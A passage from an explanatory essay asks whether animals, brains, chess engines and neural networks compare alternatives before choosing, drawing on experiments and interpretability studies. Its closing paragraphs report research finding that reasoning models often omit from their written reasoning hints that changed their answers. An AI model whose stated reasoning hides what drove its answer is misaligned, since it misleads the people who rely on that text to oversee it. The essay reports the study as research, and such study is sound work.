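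Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that their derivations were largely correct on two points but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the usual version, which concerns the probabilities of states, is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version based on whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. Friston and colleagues' paper on kinds of particle, which he co-authored, develops such a version. It no longer assumes that the system has settled into a steady pattern, but it defines a particle as something whose most likely internal paths match beliefs about the outside. The paper gives reasons to expect such matches to be common in systems whose parts do not respond proportionally, but it does not prove this. The reply therefore addresses one weakness of the older version without showing that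 ordinary objects fit the definition.

### Agency and disequilibrium

Other physicists, including Carlo Rovelli in *Agency in Physics* (2020), connect agency to differences in temperature or energy that have not yet evened out. Rovelli argues that calling something an agent leaves part of its physics out of the description. Someone studying the Moon's surface can treat a meteorite that hits it as what he calls an external agent, by ignoring what sent it there. He calls a computer that controls a door an internal agent, because we could reconstruct the workings that determine what it does. A person deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, whose workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

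Rovelli's physical model of an independent agent needs remarkably little. A warm body occasionally touches one of N cooler bodies and passes on some heat. For a while afterwards, that body is warmer than the others, so the large-scale future has branched in one of N ways, even though the exact microscopic state determined which. The event produces

I = log₂ N

bits of information, at the cost of an increase in entropy. If a sun-warmed pebble knocks against one of eight cooler ones, for example, it has "chosen" among eight alternatives and produced 3 bits. If all the pebbles had been at the same temperature, there could have been no choice.

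On Rovelli's account, the pebble is a better example of choosing than the chess program. He classes a chess computer as an internal agent, because its rules fully determine its move, and he writes that its choice produces no entropy. He allows that an independent agent might contain a complex computation about possible futures, but considers this irrelevant to the physics, because in every case we are ignoring some of the physical links. His model explains well why actions affect the future and not the past, which was one of his aims. But the alternatives it counts are branches in a large-scale description, and the warm pebble has no representation of the seven pebbles it misses.

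In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) classify Rovelli's notion of agency as weak. They place their own notion between Rovelli's and the strong one they attribute to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi.

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert set a stricter condition in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018). They define *semantic information* as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing, which for them means staying in a state of low entropy. They measure it by scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings and checking whether the system is then less able to persist. If a bacterium's swimming direction is no longer correlated with the location of food, the bacterium starves. A pebble's temperature carries information about the sunshine, but the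 pebble would last just as long without that correlation.

This condition excludes the pebble for a good reason, but it also seems to exclude the chess program. If someone scrambles the connection between the board and the position stored in the program's memory, the program plays terrible moves, but the computer remains intact. The program would have semantic information only if its survival depended on its play, for example if its owner scrapped it after a defeat. The bacterium, however, qualifies even if it swims by a fixed chemical reflex and never compares two directions. The condition therefore seems to identify things that use information to survive, whether or not they consider alternatives.

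Disequilibrium may still be necessary for considering alternatives. A system has to record the value of one option while it evaluates the next, and Rovelli argues that nothing can form such records once everything is at the same temperature. But disequilibrium is not sufficient, because candle flames and thunderstorms are also far from equilibrium, and a laptop draws on the same battery whether it compares chess moves or looks them up in a table.

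## Evidence from animals and brains

Researchers cannot read a brain's code as they can a laptop's, so they need experiments to find out whether an ape or a rat compares its options. Three kinds of evidence are relevant: the animal succeeds on new cases that a learned rule would not cover, its brain activity represents each option before it chooses, and its choice changes when an experimenter alters that activity.

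Success on new cases can show that an animal is not just repeating what worked before. But it cannot rule out every rule the animal might have learned, because some rules, like the one with cut-offs at −0.5 and 5, also cover new cases. Failure is also hard to interpret, since an animal might compare its options well but lack the skill to act on the result.

Unlike an animal's behaviour, recordings from its brain can reveal options it never takes. However, the recorded activity may not influence the choice. Similarly, some chess programs display the moves they are examining on a screen, but play just as well with the screen unplugged.

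An experimenter can test for this influence by changing the activity and seeing whether the animal chooses differently. A different choice alone shows only that the activity affects behaviour. Stimulating a nerve in a frog's leg also changes what the frog does, but the nerve doesn't represent an option. A convincing case therefore needs both a recording that shows what the activity represents and an intervention that shows the choice depends on it.

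### McCarthy's ape and frog

McCarthy believed almost no animal behaviour involves comparing consequences, but he thought experiments could prove him wrong and described two that might.

In the first, an ape can move a lever to the left or the right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize hits a baffle that deflects it to either the ape or a rival. The experimenter sets the baffle before each trial, and the ape can see the whole apparatus. McCarthy realised that the ape could simply learn which way to move the lever for each position of the baffle, so he proposed a sequence of six baffles, each with two positions, which gives 2⁶ = 64 settings. The ape would train on 32 of them. If it then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape could predict the successive bounces.

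This would exclude an ape that had only memorised the training settings. That ape would have to guess on the new ones and would get at least 24 of the 32 right only about once in 300 attempts.

It would not exclude a rule based on parity, that is, on whether a number is odd or even. McCarthy doesn't specify the exact layout, but suppose that each baffle either sends the prize across to the other side or lets it continue on the same side. Let b_i be 1 if baffle i sends the prize across and 0 if it doesn't. The prize then ends up on the side where it started if

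b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 + b_5 + b_6

is even, and on the opposite side if the sum is odd. An ape sitting on the left could get every prize by moving the lever left when the sum is even and right when it is odd. This rule works for all 64 settings, including those the ape has never seen.

An ape would probably find the rule hard to learn by association. Knowing the positions of even five baffles doesn't help it choose which way to move the lever, because changing the sixth always reverses the answer. But a learner already looking for a rule of this type could identify it from as few as seven well-chosen examples, and McCarthy's ape gets 32.

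The parity rule is also similar to following the prize. An ape that worked through the baffles in order, switching its answer between "left" and "right" at each one that sends the prize across, would go through the same sequence of lefts and rights as an ape that imagined the prize moving. Replacing a baffle with a pair of pipes that visibly cross could distinguish the two. An ape that followed the prize could adapt at once, while an ape that had learned to count baffles in a certain position would ignore the pipes and answer incorrectly.

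A more serious problem with using this test to detect a comparison is that the two lever movements always have opposite results, so the ape needs to work out only one of them. If moving the lever left would give the prize to the rival, the ape can move it right without imagining what would follow. In a better test, each movement would release a different food through its own set of baffles. The ape couldn't then infer the result of one movement from the other, so an ape that reliably got the better food would probably have worked out both.

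McCarthy's second experiment concerns a frog that sees two flies and can catch only one. He expected that the frog reacts directly to what it sees, but he described physiological findings that would change his mind. Suppose an area of the frog's brain responds differently to different kinds of fly in its mouth, and responds in the same way, perhaps more weakly, when the frog merely sees a fly. McCarthy thought we could interpret this as the frog imagining the taste. If the frog imagined the taste of each fly in turn and then consistently chose by taste, he would accept that it had simple free will.

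Taste responses to both flies would be better evidence of a comparison than the ape's success, because one of them would be to the fly that the frog leaves alone. But the frog might pick its fly by size, and the taste responses might be a side effect of looking at each one. To rule this out, an experimenter could suppress the response to the tastier fly and see whether the frog took the other.

### Two exits from one tube

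Psychologists have tried a simpler test, with two outcomes and no baffles. In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published experiments in which someone drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The subject can't tell which exit the reward will come from, and must put a hand under each to be sure of catching it. *Future thinking*, a commentary on these experiments by Seed and Dickerson, reports that two-year-old children did not consistently cover both exits, while most of the older children did. Apes performed about as well as the two-year-olds.

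Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, report the results for all 14 primates they and their colleagues had tested by then. Three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits without training, but all five went back to covering only one. This suggests that they could physically cover both exits but had not understood that doing so guaranteed success.

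Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed in 2020, as an explanation, that a subject may simulate a single outcome and treat it as what will happen, without representing it as merely possible. A child who imagines the reward coming out on the left will put a hand there and has no reason to cover the right as well.

A task with three cups shows how mistaking an imagined possibility for a fact differs from guessing. Suppose one prize is in a single cup, another is in one of a pair of cups, and the subject may open one cup. A subject who understands the situation will always open the single cup. One who picks at random will open it a third of the time. But a subject who imagines the second prize in a particular cup of the pair, and takes this for a fact, will think that two cups certainly hold prizes and should open the single cup about half the time.

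Someone with this limitation could imagine a future but could not compare it with another. A chess program also examines one move at a time, but it stores each move's score while it examines the next, and it keeps the imagined positions separate from the real one. Leahy and Carey's argument therefore shows why evidence that an animal simulates an outcome doesn't show that it considers alternatives.

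The tube test is also limited because it concerns where the reward might go, whereas a chess program's alternatives are its own possible moves. A subject could compare its own actions without being able to prepare for two events outside its control. Seed and Dickerson describe an experiment in which a toy mouse went down a forked slide and children laid out mats to catch it. Only a minority of three- to five-year-olds put down two mats, but the children could say where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way. So failing to prepare for an outcome doesn't imply being unable to represent it.

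Other researchers have asked whether covering two exits is simply awkward. Turan-Kucuk and Kibbe (2024) point out that to prepare for several outcomes, a subject must represent the possible actions as well as the possible events. They found that three-year-olds did about as well as four-year-olds after someone showed them the possible actions.

Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, tested chimpanzees with two parallel tubes. When the experimenter dropped a reward into each tube at once, the chimpanzees covered both exits on only 24.4% of trials, which suggests that the action itself was hard for them. When a single reward could come out of either tube, they covered both on only 3.4% of trials. Three chimpanzees had learned to cover both exits reliably for two rewards, but in a further experiment they did so on only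 17% to 58% of trials with one reward. The difficulty of the action therefore explains only part of their failure to cover both exits for a single reward.

*Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 15 chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee had food on two tilting platforms, and a human competitor tried to steal some by dropping a stone through a tube onto one of them. The chimpanzee could keep the food by holding the platform steady, which it had already practised. The chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials when the tube was forked and the stone might hit either one, compared with 49% when the tube was straight and only one platform was in danger. They showed no sign of improving during the test.

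Redshaw and Suddendorf replied that the chimpanzees held both platforms on about half the trials in which they had no reason to, so holding both doesn't by itself show that they had considered two possibilities. On the first trial, seven chimpanzees held both under the straight tube and eight under the forked one. The forked tube may also have drawn their attention to both pieces of food, because it had an exit above each. A chimpanzee could hold both platforms because it wanted both pieces of food, without considering that the stone might fall in either of two places.

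Engelmann, Völter and colleagues conceded the point about the tube exits in their response, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*. They cited one of their earlier experiments, in which chimpanzees stopped searching once they had found a reward in the first box, as you would expect if they thought the food was in one box or the other but not both. But they acknowledged that chimpanzees had failed a task like the one with cups, where only one location was certain to hold a reward. They proposed that researchers on both sides design experiments together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

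*Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reported the best performance so far in a version of the original task. The researchers tested 21 chimpanzees with an upside-down U-shaped tube and a single reward, so the chimpanzees could not have been trying to protect two pieces of food. In the first session of 18 trials, 11 chimpanzees covered both ends at least once, four did so on at least half the trials, and one did so on every trial. After some sessions in pairs, eight covered both ends on at least half of the trials they did alone.

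Warren and colleagues emphasise how consistent these chimpanzees were, but individual results were more mixed. Of the four that did best at first, one fell from 100% to 50% in the final session and another from 61% to 22%. Others improved greatly, including two that rose from 17% to 100%. Warren and colleagues also note that they could not exclude a simpler explanation, that the chimpanzees may have found the ends of the tube attractive because food came out of them, and reached for both without thinking about where the next piece would go.

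One could test this explanation by blocking one branch of the tube in view of the chimpanzee while leaving both ends open. An animal that reaches for anything that has produced food should still cover both ends, whereas one that imagines the food's path should cover only the end the food can reach.

Elephants have also taken the test, though an elephant has to cover both exits with one trunk. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 12 elephants, both alone and in pairs. Eight covered both exits at least once. One did so on 89 of her 299 solo trials, and no other elephant did so on more than eight. A trunk can bend across two openings by chance, so occasional successes are weak evidence of planning. Even the most successful elephant left one exit uncovered on most trials, although she had far more practice than most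 of the chimpanzees.

### Paths in the hippocampus

Because these results have so many possible explanations, it would help to observe the options in the brain directly. One way to do this is to record from the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory and navigation. Many of its cells fire mainly when a rat is in a particular place, so researchers who record many cells at once can work out which place their combined activity represents. Sometimes the activity represents a place other than the rat's current location.

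In a 2007 study, Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded activity in the hippocampus of rats making decisions in mazes built from T-shaped junctions. As a rat hesitated at a junction, the place represented in its hippocampus moved ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. The activity represented places ahead of the rat more than places behind it, so it wasn't just a memory of the path the rat had taken. Similar sweeps occurred when rats corrected a mistake.

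In 2020, Kenneth Kay and colleagues found a more regular pattern in rats running toward a fork. Activity in the hippocampus alternated between representing the two paths ahead, often switching with each cycle of a brain rhythm that repeats about eight times a second.

The rat's brain contains activity that represents a path the rat will not take, so these findings at least partly meet the condition that the pebble failed. Redshaw and Suddendorf suggest that animals may represent alternative possibilities without representing that only one of them can happen, and they regard Kay and colleagues' result as support. But neither experiment shows that the rat compared the paths. Activity that alternates so regularly might just keep track of the nearby paths, whether or not the rat is choosing between them.

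In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues tested the connection with choice using replay, a different kind of hippocampal activity. In replay, cells briefly fire in a pattern that represents somewhere the animal has been, usually while it is resting or standing still. The rats had to remember which arm of an eight-armed maze currently held a reward, and the researchers recorded replay just before each choice. The content of replay was unrelated to the rat's next choice, whereas a plan should have favoured the arm the rat was about to enter. Replay favoured places where the rat had found rewards earlier and places it had not visited recently, which suggests that replay helps to preserve memories.

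This is good evidence against treating every representation of a distant place as an option under consideration, but it does not settle what the sweeps at junctions do, because they are a different kind of activity. Some mismatch with the choice is also to be expected, since a system that considers eight arms must represent seven it doesn't enter. To show that the rat is considering the arms, one would need to find that its choice depends on how it evaluates the ones it represents. An experimenter could test this by disrupting the sweep down one arm and checking whether the rat changes its choice.

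### Values in the orbitofrontal cortex

Monkeys provide better evidence of evaluation. The orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes, contains cells whose firing varies with how much an animal values what it is offered. In 2016, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis recorded from this area in monkeys that had learned to associate pictures with rewards of different values. They first identified the pattern of activity for each value when only one picture was available. They then looked for these patterns, moment by moment, while a monkey chose between two pictures.

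The activity switched back and forth between a pattern for one picture's value and a pattern for the other's. The monkey decided faster when the activity settled mainly on the option the monkey would choose than when it switched more evenly between the two.

This activity represents how good each option is, including the one the monkey rejects, so it resembles a chess program's stored payoffs more closely than the sweeps in the hippocampus do. It also partly answers Barta's complaint that no technology could find a rejected option in his brain. But Rich and Wallis could identify the options only because they had first recorded the patterns for a few familiar pictures, and nobody has such patterns for all the comments Barta might have written.

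The recordings alone don't rule out that the switching only follows the monkey's attention and that another part of the brain makes the choice. To test whether activity in this area affects choices, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues stimulated it electrically in a 2020 study while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

The cells that represent the two juices are mixed together, so a current can't stimulate one group without the other. Ballesta and colleagues worked around this by relying on the cells' tendency to adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell goes from 0 to 20 spikes a second as its juice goes from the lowest value to the highest. If the values range from 0 to 4, two extra spikes a second represent an extra value of 0.4. If they range from 0 to 10, the same two spikes represent an extra value of 1. A current that affects both groups equally should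 therefore favour the juice with the wider range.

A weak current did shift the monkeys' choices in this direction. A strong current made their choices more erratic, as one would expect if it disrupted how they valued and compared the juices.

This is much like raising a chess program's stored payoff for a move from 0.1 to 0.9, but less precise. An engineer can change one number in a program, or in an artificial neural network, and leave the rest alone, whereas the current affected many cells at once. Still, the stimulation and the recordings together are strong evidence that these monkeys chose by comparing values. The evidence is less informative about planning, because the monkey was offered both juices and didn't have to think of the options itself or work out a series of events that would follow from each, as McCarthy's ape would.

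### Choosing first and explaining afterwards

Barta suspected that people usually choose on instinct and evaluate afterwards, and there is good evidence that they invent reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers' choices depended heavily on position:

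| Position, from left to right | Share of shoppers who chose it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 40% |

No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In later experiments, people became more likely to prefer a face after being misled into thinking they had chosen it. This supports Barta's suggestion that evaluations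 can change to fit a choice.

These results are a good reason not to rely on people's accounts of how they decided, but they don't show that people choose without comparing anything. Johansson and Hall swapped the photographs after people had chosen, so their false explanations aren't evidence of how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers may look along the whole row before deciding, which would favour the stockings they see last. A shopper who does this may compare all four pairs and still be wrong about why she prefers one.

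Barta's stronger claim needs evidence that the evaluation comes too late to affect the choice. That may be true of many everyday decisions, but it doesn't fit Ballesta and colleagues' monkeys. Changing the values changed which juice the monkeys chose, which would not have happened if they had picked one before evaluating the offers.

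## Evidence from chess programs and neural networks

A classical chess program is the clearest example of a system that considers alternatives, because its programmer wrote separate steps to list the moves, score them and compare the scores. Anyone can check what each stored number does.

### A search two moves deep

Suppose a program playing White can capture a pawn or castle, and Black has two replies to each. The program works out the four positions that could follow and scores each one for White:

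| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | Move the king | +3 | −6 |
| Capture the pawn | Take the queen | −6 | −6 |
| Castle | Advance a pawn | +1 | +1 |
| Castle | Bring out a knight | +2 | +1 |

A sensible opponent will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the program gives each of White's moves the lower of its two scores. It also records the best move so far. After it examines the capture, the record is "capture, −6". It then calculates +1 for castling, compares this with the recorded −6, and replaces the entry with "castle, +1". No moves remain, so it castles.

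Each of these items has a physical location. The rejected capture is a pattern of voltages in the list of moves, its value of −6 is another pattern, and the comparison is an instruction that the processor carries out on two stored numbers.

If an engineer changes the −6 to +2 before the program picks the lower score, the capture is worth +2 and the program captures the pawn. If she instead changes the +3 to +9, the program still castles, because it assumes Black will not choose that reply.

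A program can also reject a move without scoring it fully. Suppose it examines castling first and scores it +1. If it then finds that Black can answer the capture by taking the queen, the capture is worth at most −6, so the program can skip Black's other reply. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) lists this shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, among the techniques of Stockfish 17, the strongest chess engine at the time.

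### Strong chess without a search

Barta wondered about a good chess program that picks its move from the arrangement of the board alone, and something close to it now exists. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had an earlier version of Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which a single processor would have taken about 8,864 days to produce. They then trained *neural networks*, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple calculations, to predict these estimates without searching.

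The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data, so it was not using a lookup table.

The network received only the current board as input, so it could not detect when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which is a draw. When it was winning easily, many moves got nearly the same top score, and it could keep switching between ways of winning without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by having Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so their player, which otherwise did not search, sometimes relied on Stockfish's search.

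Their main program differs slightly from the one Barta imagined. It runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It therefore has a list of actions, an estimated payoff for each, and a comparison of them, as Salamon's definition requires, even though it never works out Black's replies one by one.

A closer match is a variant that Ruoss and colleagues trained to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly from the board. In small versions, this variant solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the program that scores each move, although much of the gap seems to come from the variant having less training data. The variant still computes a number for each possible move and plays the move with the highest, but these numbers estimate how likely Stockfish is to choose each move, not what the move would lead to. Whether the variant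 considers alternatives in McCarthy's sense depends on what the network computes in the layers before those numbers.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) aimed for playing strength instead of imitating a search. Their networks outperformed those of Ruoss and colleagues at a similar size with less computation. Another searchless network, used in the 2025 work on out-of-distribution tests, learned from Stockfish 17's choices.

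### What a decoder can supply

The numbers inside a trained network have no labels. To find out what they represent, researchers often train a small program, called a *probe*, to predict something, such as a future move, from some of those numbers.

A probe that is too powerful may compute a plan itself instead of detecting one in the system. For example, a chess engine connected to a photograph of a board could "decode" the best continuation with excellent accuracy, but the photograph contains no plan. The alternatives come from the observer's equipment, as they do in the pebble argument and in Aaronson's waterfall example.

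Researchers have several ways to guard against this:

- *Random networks.* A network with random settings still carries information about the board, in a scrambled form. If a probe is working out the answer for itself, it should do about as well on a random network as on a trained one.
- *Simple probes.* A probe that can only add up a few weighted numbers cannot play chess. Researchers can also give the same probe the raw board to see how much it achieves without the network.
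- *Interventions.* If the network uses the numbers that the probe reads, changing them should change the network's behaviour in a predictable way, and random changes of the same size should not.

A good result on the random network or the raw board is a warning sign. If both results are poor, that suggests the trained network has computed something, but not that it uses what it computed.

### Look-ahead in Leela

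Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, normally combines its network with a search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

The experiment used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not, each with a single winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. A probe correctly identified the third move's destination square in 92% of puzzles, while the same kind of probe on a random network was correct in 15%.

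Jenner and colleagues then ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the numbers for one square into a run on the original board. Doing this in layer 10 for the third move's square reduced support for the correct move, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most sensitive unrelated square would lower that probability only to about 37%.

They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero had a much larger effect than setting all the other 4,095 to zero at once. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%.

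This is good evidence that the network's choice depends on a move it would make later, but that move belongs to the line the network chose. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, and their puzzles were poorly suited to testing this, because each had one winning line and the network had found it.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for signs that the network represents a second line of play. He used 609 puzzles with a main line and an alternative of about equal merit, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Disrupting the square of either line's first move made the network favour the other line. Disrupting the square of the alternative line's third move often made it favour the main line too. This suggests that the network represents what would follow from each of two first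 moves, and that both continuations affect its choice.

Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the probe's accuracy there was low. But disrupting a square that only the opponent would move to had no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles. The worked search, by contrast, depended entirely on Black's replies. The opponent's moves may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or the method may miss information spread over many squares. Cruz acknowledges that he cannot tell whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

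### Moves that the network finds and rejects

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found rejected moves in Leela by another method. They fed the numbers from each intermediate layer into the network's final stage, which turns them into probabilities for moves. They collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the last layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one.

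The earlier look-ahead experiments gave similar results for these rejected moves. A probe found the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Random networks also did worse on these puzzles, however. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, setting a single number to zero cut the probability of the rejected move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network therefore represented part of what would follow from a move it was not going to play.

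It is less clear that the network rejected the move by comparing results. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, so they shifted the numbers in layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved. Random shifts had much smaller effects.

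The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network preferred. But it produces those ratings only when it receives the later positions as new inputs, so the network doesn't have them to compare during the original choice. A search could supply them, and with enough searching the full engine does find the winning moves.

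The shift is weaker evidence about why the network rejects them. Sandmann and colleagues calculated its direction from Stockfish's definitions of threats and king safety, by finding which changes would alter the network's preferences. This shows that the output depends on that direction, but not that the network represents king safety as Stockfish defines it.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the calculations of a newer Leela network into thousands of *features*, patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "one of the player's own pawns is on this square". For each of the network's two preferred moves, they picked out the 100 most influential features. On average, about 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both. The overlap was under 2% when the network strongly favoured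 one move and about 8% when it was undecided.

In one position, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network split its probability between three moves. Lin and colleagues traced the hesitation to an apparently irrelevant pawn on g2. They tried removing the pawn from the board, and then leaving the board alone and removing only the feature that registers the pawn:

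| Condition | Queen takes h7 | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Pawn removed from the board | 91.7% | 0.26% | 0.61% |
| Pawn's feature removed from the network | 90.6% | 1.20% | 0.28% |

They also made the checkmate less attractive by copying a feature for "an enemy rook defends this square" onto h7, which no rook defended. The probability of the queen's capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. The edit inserted a false belief about what the capture would lead to, and the network's preference changed accordingly.

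These interventions act on parts of a position, though, not on a stored payoff for a whole move. The small overlap suggests that the network processes its candidate moves largely separately, but it does not show that the network compares their consequences. Lin and colleagues studied only one network, and their names for features are approximate. For some tactical features, the name fitted only about 70% of the cases in which the feature was active.

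### Routes through a maze of boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The network has sets of internal numbers for each square of the board and updates them three times before each action.

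Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe took 32 numbers as input and had only 160 adjustable settings. The probes did far better with the network's internal numbers than with the raw board. When their predictions were drawn as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

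The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the network then solved 90% to 99% of levels by the long route when the routes were for the player, and 56% to 81% when they were for a box. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in only 4% to 34% of cases. In the examples they show, the arrows further along the route also changed, which suggests that the intervention altered a plan and not just the next step.

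The probes learned from what the network later did, and they give each square one label at a time. They are therefore good at finding the plan the network will follow but badly suited to finding two routes that it represents at the same time. On some example boards, the arrows first trace a short, blocked route and then switch to a longer one. The abandoned route looks like a rejected option, but Bush and colleagues did not find a stored score for it, and they present these boards as illustrations, which don't show how often such switches happen.

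There is stronger evidence that the plan develops over time. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved with each round of updates. Earlier work had found that networks of this design solve more levels when given extra time. During training, this benefit appeared at about the same stage as the internal routes, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve them.

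### Rhymes and written reasoning

Language models write a word or part of a word at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated the internal workings of one such model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one rhyming couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the model had begun to prepare rhymes by the break between the lines, and it wrote the second line to end with "rabbit". It could instead have improvised the second line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

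At that break, the researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", although this did not rhyme. The model had therefore represented "habit" even though it would normally have used "rabbit". But the researchers did not show that it had worked out a line for each word and judged which was better. Their method also describes a simplified copy of the model, and it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

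*What's the plan?* (2026) uses simpler methods to test many models, looking for a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line. Altering a model's internal numbers can change its answer to a question or the rhyme it produces, for example to words ending in "-ight". This supports the idea that models prepare for later words. However, a representation of "-ight" covers "night", "light" and many other words, so it need not contain any of them as a separate option.

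Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may list several options with arguments for each. This text is much easier to read than a network's internal numbers, but it could have as little effect on the answer as a screen has on the chess moves it displays. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This changed the answer much more often on some tasks than on others.

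Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints into questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Written reasoning can therefore leave out something that affected the answer, but this doesn't show that the options in the text had no effect. Testing that would require changing what the text says about one option, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the model switches to another.
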